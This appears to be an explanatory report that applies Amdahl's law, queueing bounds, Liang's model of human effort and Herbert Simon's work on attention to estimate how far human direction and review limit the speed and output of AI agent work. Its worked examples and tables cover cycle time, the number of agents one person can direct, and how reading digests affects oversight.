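# Amdahl's law and human direction: how far waiting for people limits AI work

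## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about speeding up only part of a job. The time taken by the part that keeps its old pace limits how fast the whole job can go, however fast the rest becomes. The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who argued in 1967 that machines with many processors would disappoint their builders. Recent writers have applied the law to work that people share with AI systems. Liang (2026) bases a model of such work on it in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, use it in *When AI builds itself* to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

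In AI work, human direction is the part that keeps its old pace. People set a goal for the AI systems, review what they produce and choose the next step. If people must do these things and cannot do them much faster than they do now, their time limits how fast the work can go, even when the AI systems finish their part instantly.

### The work cycle

A research project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how the parts fit together. People chose the problem, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. The scale ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The work then passed to a group of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person at each step. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings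 and tried again, for a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the gap between the bottom and top of the scale, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. After a finding like that, people have to decide whether to adapt the method, change the test or drop the idea.

A work cycle consists of setting a goal, machine work, review and choosing the next step, and a long project is a chain of such cycles. The division of labour looks much the same in everyday programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*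 (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives examples from other professions, including a physician who decides whether to trust a diagnostic tool's recommendation and a lawyer who drafts with AI but still has to verify the citations.

Liang divides the human effort more finely, into specifying the task, breaking it into pieces an agent can handle, verifying the output and correcting errors. The first two belong mostly to setting the goal and the last two to review, although a correction often starts another round.

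In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services": many systems, each focused on a task such as translation or engineering design, which together could cover the range of a general intelligence and develop new services. These systems serve "concrete human goals" that come from outside them, so someone must supply the direction. Drexler recognised that human involvement can cause delays as well as improve safety, and argued that people could guide research from outside its fastest loop.

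### Amdahl's argument about parallel computers

By 1967 computer designers had been arguing for over a decade about whether the single processor had reached its limits. Many thought that real advances would come only from connecting many processors to work on one problem. Amdahl (1967) disagreed because about 40% of the instructions in production runs were for "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. This housekeeping appeared to be sequential, meaning that each step had to wait for the one before, so extra processors could not share the work.

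Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would reduce it from 40 units in every 100 units of work to 20. Even if the other 60 units took no time, the machine would run only 5 times as fast as before. Cutting the housekeeping to a third would make it 7.5 times as fast. Amdahl put the upper limit at five to seven times.

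The rival machine was the ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer with 64 processors in its first version. HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015) recounts Amdahl's debate with Daniel Slotnick about it at the conference. Amdahl estimated that the operating system of such a machine would use 25 to 45% of its processor cycles, and predicted a speed-up of two to four times from all 64 processors. The printed paper contains no equations. The formula was on Amdahl's slides, and Willis Ware called it "Amdahl's law" in a RAND report three years later.

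HPCwire also reports that Amdahl never intended his argument for systems in which separate processors, each with its own memory, follow their own instructions, and that he supported such systems in later years. A team of AI agents is more like these systems than like the ILLIAC IV. The case for applying the law to agents therefore has to rest on the algebra and on whether the human part of the work really is sequential.

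### The formula and a running example

Let h be the human time in one work cycle and m the machine time at the starting speed, so that the cycle takes h + m. Now make the machine part k times faster and leave the human part alone. The cycle takes h + m/k, and the speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = (h + m) / (h + m/k)

Write s for the human share, h/(h + m), which is the human fraction of the cycle before any speed-up. Dividing the top and bottom by h + m gives the usual form of the law:

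S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the term (1 − s)/k shrinks towards zero and S rises towards 1/s, the limit on the speed-up from faster or more numerous machines while the human part stays the same. Amdahl's prediction for the ILLIAC IV can be checked by setting k = 64, which gives a speed-up of 3.8 for a sequential share of 25% and 2.2 for a share of 45%. In Liang's version, the processors are agents and s is the fraction of decisions in which an agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants.

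Suppose a cycle takes 10 hours, of which 1 is human time and 9 are machine time. The human share is 0.1, so speeding up the machine work can make the cycle at most 10 times faster.

| Machine speed-up (k) | Machine time | Whole cycle | Speed-up of the cycle (S) | Human part of the new cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 10 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.09 hours | 1.09 hours | 9.2 | 92% |
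| 1,000 | 0.009 hours | 1.009 hours | 9.9 | 99% |
| no limit | 0 | 1 hour | 10 | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement in machine speed saves about eight hours per cycle. The second saves 49 minutes, and the third saves less than five minutes. The turning point comes at k = 9, when machine time and human time are both one hour and the cycle runs at half its maximum speed.

Beyond that point, shortening the human hour helps more than speeding up the machines. With machines already 100 times faster, doubling their speed raises the total speed-up from 9.2 to 9.6, while halving the human hour raises it to 17. Amdahl reached the same conclusion about processors, arguing that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

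A human share of 5% still allows a speed-up of up to 20 times, and a share of 1% allows up to 100 times. Anthropic's essay treats direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, and infers that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. Amdahl's law permits large gains at those percentages, but s measures the share of elapsed time, which can differ from the share of the work.

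The formula also assumes that people and machines take turns, that the job stays the same size (Gustafson's law drops this condition), that the human time does not change when the machines speed up, and that all of the machine time shrinks together. Liang points out that faster machine reasoning cannot remove the time that laboratory experiments and clinical trials take. If one of the nine machine hours in the example were a laboratory test, two hours of the cycle would be fixed and the ceiling would fall from 10 to 5.

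The formula also assumes that machine work cannot replace human work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates it at 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production, so some replacement does happen. But in the standard economic model, whenever the elasticity is below one, adding AI to a fixed amount of human effort can raise output only up to a limit.

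### Latency and throughput

The speed-up in the table is a reduction in latency, the elapsed time to finish one project. Throughput is the number of cycles or projects finished per day. Latency and throughput can change independently, and people who argue about whether AI has made work faster often mean different measures. Amdahl's paper uses "throughput" where this report would use "latency".

In the running example, a person with a single project works for one hour and then has nothing to do for nine. If the same person has ten projects, each starting an hour after the last, a cycle finishes every hour. Throughput rises tenfold without a faster machine, but each cycle still takes ten hours. This greatly helps a team with a long list of minor faults. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that the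 work would have taken a person four years. Running more projects doesn't help a team that is waiting for one urgent repair.

Throughput is also limited. Each cycle needs an hour of the person's time, so one person can complete at most one cycle per working hour, whether by running many slow projects or one very fast one. Beyond ten projects, adding more only lengthens the queue. With 20 in progress, each cycle takes 20 hours: one with the person, nine with the machines and ten in the queue. Osmani similarly argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that starting eight coding agents doesn't speed up the developer's judgement and only adds to the work waiting for it. A second person would double the throughput, but each cycle would still need an hour of human direction.

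Published figures on AI and programming mostly measure throughput, and they count different things. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared software firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from about 700 firms. It found that coding agents raised the lines of code written by 30%. Its estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that firms marked as resolved, so much of the extra code evidently did not become extra output. None of these figures measures how long a particular project took from start to finish.

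### Attention time and waiting time

The human part of a cycle can also include two different quantities. Attention time is the minutes a person spends thinking about a piece of work. Waiting time is the time an agent is idle until a person responds. If an agent stops at four in the afternoon to ask which of two databases to use, and the engineer sees the question at nine the next morning and answers in two minutes, the decision takes two minutes of attention but delays the project by 17 hours.

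The running example assumes that the person spends the whole human hour paying attention to the work. If the person also took four hours to get to the results, the cycle would last 14 hours, and five of those would remain however fast the machines became. The ceiling on speedup would drop from 10 to 2.8. The person's throughput need not fall, because they can spend those four hours on other projects. Waiting time mainly increases latency, and a firm can reduce it by scheduling better or keeping someone on call. Attention time limits both latency and throughput, and it falls only if people spend less time thinking about each cycle.

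Reviews can take longer because the queue has grown or because each piece of work needs more reviewing. Chen and Stratton found that review times rose after firms adopted coding agents. A larger share of code updates also needed revision, and reviews involved more comments, which suggests that a longer queue was not the only cause and that reviewers had more to do on each piece of work.

### Where the views part

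People agree on the algebra but disagree about the numbers that go into it, and about whether the human part has to stay inside the cycle at all. If an agent moves from 10-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks, the review may grow tenfold or may still take an hour. Halving the review time nearly doubles the speed of a cycle that already has fast machines, but the shorter review may miss errors that the longer one would have caught. It is also unclear whether people could set the direction from outside the cycle, without the machines having to stop for them.

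People also disagree about whether this limit is welcome. It may improve safety by holding AI work to a pace that people can follow, but it may equally give any company in a hurry a reason to remove people from the process.

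## The case that human direction sets a ceiling

People who want to keep directing AI work could try to escape the limit by putting more agents on a project, running more projects at once, or handing over bigger tasks. The case for a ceiling depends on showing that each of these stops helping while a person still has to direct the work.

### One project

In a single project, the goal of each work cycle depends on the review of the previous cycle. A team looking for the cause of a server fault reads the first test results, suspects the database and sends the agents to examine it, a goal the team could not have set before seeing those results. Twenty such cycles, at one human hour and nine machine hours each, take 200 hours. A thousand extra agents might cut the machine time to almost nothing, but the project would still take at least 20 hours because the human hours must come one after another.

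Agents could also work ahead by starting on every next step the person might choose while the person is still reading. This takes machine time out of the cycle, but the person still has to read one set of results before knowing which of the next sets matters. The amount of work also grows quickly. With four plausible choices at each review, preparing for three reviews means running 84 pieces of work to use three.

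Liang gives a reason to expect such chains in original work: people often don't know what they want until they have seen partial results, so they can't write all their instructions in advance. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI agents can handle literature reviews and standard code but tend to make conventional choices on unfamiliar problems, so the researcher's share of the effort rises sharply as tasks become more novel.

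Liang applies the argument to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is a series of insights, each building on the last, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to ten times, so the century of progress would take at least ten years. The 10% is an assumption, however, and if insights made up only 1% of the work, the minimum would fall to one year.

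Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether Amdahl's law predicts how teams of agents perform. They gave teams of one to five agents coding jobs with 20 subtasks each, and assigned the subtasks in advance to keep coordination problems small. In the most serial jobs, 16 subtasks depended on one another, and extra agents brought almost no gain. In the most parallel jobs, 18 subtasks were independent, and extra agents did speed up the work, though by less than the maximum under Amdahl's law, which is 3.6 times for five agents. The experiment shows that dependent steps hold agents back, but because no people took part, it doesn't show how much of human direction consists of dependent steps.

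### Many projects

Now suppose that one person directs N agents, each with its own project. A cycle needs h hours of the person's time and m/k hours of machine work, so each agent can complete at most one cycle every h + m/k hours. Together the agents can complete at most N/(h + m/k) cycles per hour, and they reach that rate only if none of them ever waits for the person. The person, meanwhile, can complete at most 1/h cycles per hour. The throughput X cannot exceed either limit:

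X ≤ the smaller of N/(h + m/k) and 1/h

This is a standard result in computer performance analysis. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter, derives it for people at terminals who share one computer and pause to think between requests. With agents, the person is the shared resource, and the time the agents spend working replaces the pause for thought.

The two limits are equal when N = (h + m/k)/h, the number of agents one person can keep busy. With fewer agents, the person is idle some of the time, and with more, the extra agents wait in a queue. In the running example, h is one hour and m is nine hours.

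| Machine speed-up (k) | Length of a cycle | Cycles per 8-hour day with one agent | Agents one person can keep busy | Most cycles per 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.5 hours | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.9 hours | 4.2 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.09 hours | 7.3 | 1.1 | 8 |
| no limit | 1 hour | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The number of agents falls because the person can attend to other projects only while the first agent is working. Nine hours of machine work leave time for nine one-hour reviews of other projects. When the same work takes 54 minutes, the agent returns new results before the person has finished one other review. So if a firm makes its ten agents ten times faster, it still gets eight cycles a day, and about eight of the agents are waiting for review at any moment.

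The table counts only the hours when the person is available. If the agents also work through the night, eight agents at the original speed are enough instead of ten, but the person can still do only eight reviews a day.

Even eight cycles a day is optimistic, because it assumes that each result arrives when the person is free to deal with it. *Bounds on Performance* gives the worst case, in which each agent always queues behind all the others. Throughput is then N/(Nh + m/k), and ten agents at the original speed complete 4.2 cycles a day.

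One agent completes 0.8 cycles a day, so ten agents produce between 5.3 and 10 times as much as one. Amdahl's law gives the same lower figure for the speed-up of a single project when the machines become ten times faster. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, explains the match with a model of one repairman and many machines, in which each machine runs for a time Z before it breaks down and each repair takes a time S. Gunther proved that if all the machines break down together, throughput rises with the number of machines exactly as in Amdahl's law, with S/(S + Z) as the sequential share. If S is the human time h and Z is the machine time m, that share is h/(h + m), the human share of the work cycle. The ceiling of 10 therefore applies to a person's total output as well as to the speed of one project.

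This derivation also removes one doubt about applying Amdahl's law to agents, that Amdahl had a different kind of computer in mind. The machines in the repair model can be entirely independent of one another, as long as they all depend on the same repairman.

### When the person is overloaded

The bound assumes that a review takes the same time no matter how many projects the person is following. Engineers at OpenAI found that most of them could comfortably manage three to five sessions of its coding agent, Codex, at a time. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity fell. The bound predicts that output levels off, so the fall suggests that each piece of direction had begun to take longer.

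Gunther extends the repair model to cover this case by letting the repair time grow with the queue. Suppose each additional project in the queue adds six minutes to the one-hour review. If all the agents need attention at the same time, ten of them produce 3.6 times as much as one, but twenty produce only 3.0 times as much. Past a certain number, adding agents reduces total output.

Tasks can wait a long time for a person's attention even when that person has some time to spare. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an organisation in which tasks compete for limited human attention. Waiting times grow without limit if work arrives as fast as people can process it. When requests for one-hour reviews arrive at random, the standard formula gives an average wait of two hours if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 4.5 hours at 90%, and 9.5 hours at 95%. Anyone who wants agents to get quick answers therefore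 has to plan for fewer than eight cycles a day.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that, across a whole organisation, the number of outputs that need review multiplied by the time a proper review takes cannot exceed the reviewers' available time. If a firm keeps producing more than its reviewers can properly check, it can let the queue grow or let people review less carefully. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the second case, in which approval remains a formal requirement but reviewers rely increasingly on indirect signals and understand less of what they approve. A firm can therefore appear to exceed the limit by counting approvals that involve little real direction.

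Speeding up one part of a system can reduce overall performance if the change also slows the bottleneck. *Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that wanted to replace slow computers at 20 sites. One candidate had a disk about twice as fast as the old one but a slightly slower processor, and after talking to the vendor the company expected performance to improve by a factor of 1.5 to 2. But the processor was the bottleneck, and tests confirmed that the new machine would perform worse than the old one with about 15 or more terminals in use. A faster AI model could have a similar effect. If its work takes 66 minutes to review instead of 60, a fully occupied reviewer completes 7.3 cycles a day instead of eight.

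Many software teams report that they have reached this point. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports the same bottleneck in an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. As the agents' output rose, people's capacity to check it became the limit, and the team eventually stopped requiring human review. Both sources support the existence of a bottleneck, but neither measures how long a review takes, so they don't give a value for h.

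### Bigger tasks: Liang's model

The bound limits the number of cycles, but the amount of work in each cycle can vary. A person who can manage eight reviews a day could direct ten times as much work by handing over tasks ten times as large, if each still took an hour to direct. Liang argues that larger tasks would take longer to direct, because human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task.

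The model treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort H again consists of specification, verification, correction and decomposition, each of which the model makes proportional to E. Specification takes νE effort, since only the novel decisions need instructions. Verification grows because a larger task produces more output, and a meaningful check has to cover at least some fraction of it. Correction grows because small errors add up as the agent works, so the person has to step in at regular intervals.

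If c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of verification, correction and decomposition, the total is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Doubling the task doubles the human effort, so the human share, and therefore the ceiling, stays the same as tasks grow. If the cycle in the running example grows from 10 hours to 100, the human part grows from one hour to ten, and the ceiling remains at 10. If human effort grew only with the square root of task size, the human part would be 3.2 hours alongside 90 hours of machine work, and the ceiling would be nearly 30. If the human part stayed at one hour, the ceiling would be 91.

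Liang goes further and argues that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, when the agent can handle everything, does not grow at all, with no possibility in between. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, perhaps to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, but a task twice as large still needs twice as much direction. Liang finds that effort also grows in proportion to the task for teams of people, although a team can finish sooner.

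The model depends on five assumptions, and Liang sets out what would happen if each were false.

| Assumption | What would happen if it were false |
|---|---|
| A1. Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs its own instruction. | One high-level instruction could settle many decisions, and specification might grow more slowly than the task. |
| A2. Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant fraction are novel. | Agents would get some uncertain decisions right. Effort would fall but still grow in proportion to the task. |
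| A3. Checking requires a person to inspect the output. | Automated tests or formal proofs could do the checking, and the cost of verification might stop growing. |
| A4. The person already knows what they want. | In exploratory work, people would have to react to results as they came, which strengthens the case for a limit. An agent with goals of its own would need no instructions, a case outside the model. |
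| A5. The agent does not learn during the task. | Novelty would fall as the work went on, and specification could grow far more slowly than the task. |

### The simulations

Liang simulated the model with tasks of nine sizes, from 10 decisions to 5,000, and ran each size 50 times. For each decision, the program first drew a random number to determine whether it was novel. If it was, the person spent one unit of effort specifying it. The agent then attempted the decision, and the person spent two units correcting each error the agent failed to catch.

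The first three settings differed only in the share of novel decisions. In each, the agent got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, caught none of its own errors and required 0.05 units of checking by the person per decision. The fourth setting had a more capable agent, which got 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, caught 80% of its own errors and required 0.02 units of checking per decision. The program did not include the work of decomposition.

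Liang then fitted a curve of the form H ~ E^α to the results. If α is 1, doubling the task doubles the effort, and if it is 0.5, doubling the task raises the effort by 41%.

| Setting | Novel decisions | Fitted exponent | Human effort per decision at 5,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.999 | 0.377 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 1.004 | 0.841 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.002 | 1.990 |
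| More capable agent | 30% | 1.004 | 0.360 |

Liang sets the effort of working without an agent at 1. In the high-novelty setting, directing the agent takes about twice that effort, so a sensible person would not delegate the work.

Readers can calculate the last column from the settings without running the program. With medium novelty, specification takes 0.30 units of effort per decision and checking takes 0.05. Correcting the 24.5% of decisions that the agent gets wrong adds 0.49, for a total of 0.84. With the more capable agent, corrections fall to 0.04, and specification, still at 0.30, becomes more than four-fifths of the remaining effort. But specification stays at 0.30 only because Liang kept the novel share at 30%, and a more capable agent might also be better at guessing what people want.

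A second simulation varied how much the agent could infer about what the person wanted. Human effort per decision fell from 1.05 when the agent could infer nothing to 0.06 when it could infer 99%. Total effort still grew in proportion to task size, but it was more than 17 times smaller. The ceiling can therefore be very high even with proportional growth. Its height depends on the human effort per decision, which the model takes as an input.

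### How far the model supports a ceiling

The model assumes that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a constant fraction of decisions are novel, so total effort has to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang acknowledges this, calling the result "essentially bookkeeping" and noting that the simulations do not prove the model. The fitted exponents are near 1.0 because the effort the program adds up for each decision does not change with task size.

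The same choice rules out intermediate rates of growth. Because the four terms are each proportional to E, their sum can grow more slowly than E only if all four constants are zero. If the constants fell as tasks grew, intermediate rates would appear. Liang calls the absence of such rates the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

The studies that Liang offers as consistent with the model do not show whether human time grows in proportion to task size either. In one, a randomised trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. That trial measured how the tools affected the time people spent on tasks of a given size. To test for proportional growth, researchers would have to give people tasks of increasing size, keep the agent and the kind of work the same, and measure the human time.

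Assumption A1 looks doubtful for much ordinary work. A firm that decides once how its software should handle dates has settled the question for every page that displays a date. Liang replies that the total specification would still grow at least as fast as E^(1−ε) in practice, for some positive number ε (epsilon), but does not derive this or give ε a value. If ε is 0.1, a task ten times as large needs 7.9 times as much specification. If ε is 0.5, it needs 3.2 times as much, which is the kind of intermediate growth the model rules out.

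Liang's written argument also differs from one of the simulations on the effect of automatic checking. Liang argues that tests do not reduce the effort of specification, because knowing whether an answer is right does not tell the agent what the right answer is. But in the simulation's formula, perfect automatic checking removes 80% of the human effort that novelty adds. With 30% of decisions novel, human effort per decision then falls from 0.37 to 0.08. An agent that can try many answers against a good test may therefore need much less instruction than the written argument implies.

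Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents can learn during the task. Suppose the chance that a decision is novel is 1 for the first decision, one-half for the second, one-third for the third and so on. Over 5,000 decisions, the person would have to specify only about nine, compared with 500 if a constant 10% were novel. The number of decisions to specify would then grow with the logarithm of task size. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no system could learn this way, since agents add to the text they are working from during a task but do not update their weights, the numbers set by training.

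That may be too strict a test. An agent that reads a correction and applies it to every later decision in the task has reduced novelty, whether or not its weights have changed. Lopopolo's team did something like this by turning engineers' review comments into written guidance and automatic rules for the agents. But even if agents learn what people want, their work still needs checking. If checking still takes 0.05 units of effort per decision, 5,000 decisions need 250 units, and total effort still grows in proportion to the task. The limit will remain unless checking also takes less effort per decision.

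Some goals may need very little direction. Liang considers an instruction to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction is short, and the result is easy to check. If the person has no other wishes, human effort stays the same however much work the agent does. But most people would discover other wishes along the way, such as wanting the app to be clearly legal or to last more than six months. Liang expects more of these discoveries as the work gets more complex, with few in searching for a computer program's best settings and many in designing a product.

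Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, reaches a narrower limit from a separate model, which divides the human work an agent saves by the time a person spends planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. As people and agents build up shared records, the time spent on questions can fall towards zero, and so can review time if automatic checks and other agents take over the reviewing. Planning time cannot fall to zero because the person still has to convey whatever is new about the task, and people can speak at only about 20 bits per second. Loosmore offers no measurements and lists how to measure novelty as an open problem.

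In this model, the limit applies to each new task, and repeating a task can spread the human time over many runs. If a person spends an hour setting up a report that an agent then produces 100 times, the setup averages 36 seconds per report, plus some upkeep as circumstances change. Liang also accepts that the novel fraction shrinks as agents and organisations gain experience, and concludes that how fast it shrinks, and in which tasks, matters more than the exponent.

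## Herbert Simon on attention as the scarce resource

People who direct AI agents spend part of their time reading what the agents produce. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in Economics for research on decision-making in organisations, examined the same difficulty in the age of the photocopier. His lecture "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" was part of a series that Johns Hopkins University and the Brookings Institution held in Washington between September 1969 and May 1970. Greenberger's *Computers, communications, and the public interest* (1971) includes the lecture and the discussion that followed.

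### The cost of reading

Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He led up to this with a comparison to rabbits, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints. His neighbours had bought their daughter a pair that turned out to be male and female, and there were soon plenty of rabbits. Whether a place has too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce they have to eat. In the same way, whether people have too much information depends on how much attention they can give it.

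Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the people who read it. Simon suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. In an invented example, a $3 newspaper costs $33 for someone who reads it for 45 minutes and values their time at $40 an hour, and $30 of that is reading time.

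When people wrote 30-page reports themselves, the work involved limited how many there were. An AI agent can write one in minutes, but a person still needs an hour to read it.

Caulfield's *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018) reproduces another of Simon's examples, about a foreign office whose teletypes couldn't print incoming dispatches fast enough during busy periods in world affairs. The office replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume. The software firms that Chen and Stratton studied had a similar problem when coding agents wrote more code and review times rose.

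Simon blamed habits that people had formed when information was scarce. Americans grew up on stories of Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book, and most of them could not bring themselves to throw away a bound volume. Simon said these habits made sense in a world of clay tablets and scribes, but not in one of broadcasting and Xerox machines.

### The design test

Simon had already criticised fixed rules about how many subordinates a manager should have. In the lecture, he proposed a test for whether a new computer or department would leave everyone else with less to attend to. *Information and Attention*, an essay on the lecture, quotes the test, which requires the new system to absorb more information "previously received by others" than it produces.

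The quoted words make the test strict, because a system can save attention only on material that people used to read. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 pages of technical documents and writes a 30-page report that takes an hour to read. If nobody at the firm would have read the documents, the agent has added an hour of reading and removed none. In general, if people used to spend A hours on the material that a system now handles, and they now spend B hours on its output, the system saves A − B hours. Here A is zero and B is one. The report may still be worth an hour of someone's time, but it doesn't save the firm any attention.

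A system can pass Simon's test in two ways. It can receive and store information that people would otherwise have to deal with, or it can turn that information into something that takes less time to absorb. Simon thought designers should begin with how much information a system could keep away from people, because a manager's information system was meant to cut the time the manager spent receiving information. Designers usually began instead with the information the system would supply. Simon later noted that early systems of this kind had flooded executives with trivial data until the executives learned to ignore the systems.

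### What Deutsch and Shubik answered

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the panel, thought attention involved much more than focusing on something. In Caulfield's account, Deutsch said people have to recognise roughly what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it by asking what it resembles, decide how to respond, carry out the response and learn from the result. Several of these steps depend on memory, and Deutsch worried about how readily Simon would discard what universities taught. Without historical knowledge, many of the abstractions people use to interpret events could lose their meaning. Someone who had read only digests of a project for a year might similarly struggle to interpret the next one.

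Deutsch also wanted organisations to accept some redundancy. If information can reach people by several routes, no single bottleneck can keep it from them.

The economist Martin Shubik agreed that the best information system was not necessarily the one that processed the most data. His example was the ordinary shareholder, whom full financial accounts do little to protect, because a company can easily swindle unwary investors with details and footnotes they don't understand. This qualifies Simon's test, since a short document can take a long time to understand and can still mislead. Shubik was also uneasy about where the technology might lead, and imagined a television demagogue with instant feedback from viewers.

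The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger summed up Simon's principles and said that it remained for others to apply them to particular organisations.

### An invented case: ten agents and one reader

Suppose ten agents each write 30 pages a day. At two minutes a page, one person needs 10 hours to read all 300 pages. The person also spends 12 minutes deciding what each agent should do next, which adds two hours. If each agent hands in a one-page digest instead, the reading takes 20 minutes.

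| What the person reads | Reading | Deciding | Total for ten agents | Agents one person can direct in an 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 pages | 10 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours | 6 |
| Ten one-page digests | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes | 34 |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 40 |

The digests cut reading time by a factor of 30, but the person's total time falls only by a factor of about five. Amdahl's law applies here to the person's time alone. Deciding took a sixth of that time at the start, so shorter digests can never reduce the total by more than a factor of six. With the digests, deciding takes up 86% of the person's remaining time.

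The gain is still large. If the human hour in the running example is split the same way, into 50 minutes of reading and 10 of deciding, digests cut it to just under 12 minutes and raise the ceiling from 10 to 51. But the result of Simon's test depends on what people were reading before. The digests save 9 hours and 40 minutes a day compared with reading all 300 pages, but they add 20 minutes of daily reading compared with the time before the firm had agents, when none of those pages existed.

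A digest does not remove the work of deciding what one wants. It may show that one design is cheaper and another is faster, but the person still has to choose between cost and speed. Simon later drew a distinction between parallel and serial work that resembles Amdahl's. A government can fight fires, pave roads and collect refuse at the same time, but when forming important new policies, it can attend to only one or a few matters at once, and the rest must wait.

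A well-designed digest might still help a person decide a little faster. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes a 1954 study in which Simon and colleagues looked at the accounting departments of seven organisations. Managers used the figures partly as a score-card, to see how well they were doing, and partly to find out which problems to look into. A digest that reports only that all tests passed is a score-card, but if it also points out two results that contradict each other, it gives the person a problem to look into. Robert Simons, a different researcher, studied 19 large companies in 1991 and found that top managers used their control systems selectively to focus on strategic uncertainties, which helped generate new initiatives.

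### What the reader never sees

The obvious objection to digests is that whoever writes them decides what the person will never see. Simon's test is only a minimum requirement and doesn't prevent this, since a system that took in everything and reported nothing would pass it.

An agent can leave important things out of a digest without meaning to. Jonaityte and Warglien cite research by Dearborn and Simon, who showed that industrial executives noticed the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's work. An agent told to make a program faster might likewise fail to mention a small loss of accuracy. Omissions can also affect the person's goals. Liang points out that people often discover what they want by looking at partial results, so some of the 300 pages the person skips might have changed the next instruction. A digest can therefore save reading time but lead to worse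 decisions, even when every sentence in it is true.

One remedy is to read a random sample of the full reports. Suppose three of the 300 pages contain something important that the digests omit. Fifteen pages chosen at random take half an hour to read and have about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three. If the agents keep omitting things at that rate, ten daily samples have a 79% chance of including at least one such page. Sampling is much better at exposing repeated omissions than at catching one urgent problem. *Information and Attention* similarly recommends that managers regularly watch how their teams solve problems if they want to trust them with most of the work.

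The person could also have access to the full record. This is Simon's first way of saving attention, since stored pages take no time until someone reads them. With a complete record, the person can follow up a surprising line in a digest, and an investigator can find out afterwards what went wrong. It does little to help a reader who has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Reading a full report also takes an hour, so a person who reads one a day spends three times as long on it as on all ten digests.

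Deutsch's argument for redundancy suggests adding a second digest from a separate source. If each digest omits 10% of the important points, and the omissions are unrelated, only 1% are missing from both. But if the second digest omits half of what the first omitted, 5% are missing from both. Two agents with the same model and instructions could well overlap this much, so the second digest needs to come from an agent with a different model or different instructions, or from a person.

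These protections use up some of the attention that the digests saved. With a daily sample of 15 pages and a second set of digests, the person in the invented case spends 70 minutes reading instead of 20. If the sampling grows with the number of agents, one person can direct 25 agents instead of 34. That is still four times as many as when the person read everything, so the safeguards look acceptable in this case. The person could direct fewer agents if judging the sampled pages required reading whole reports.

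### Rational inattention

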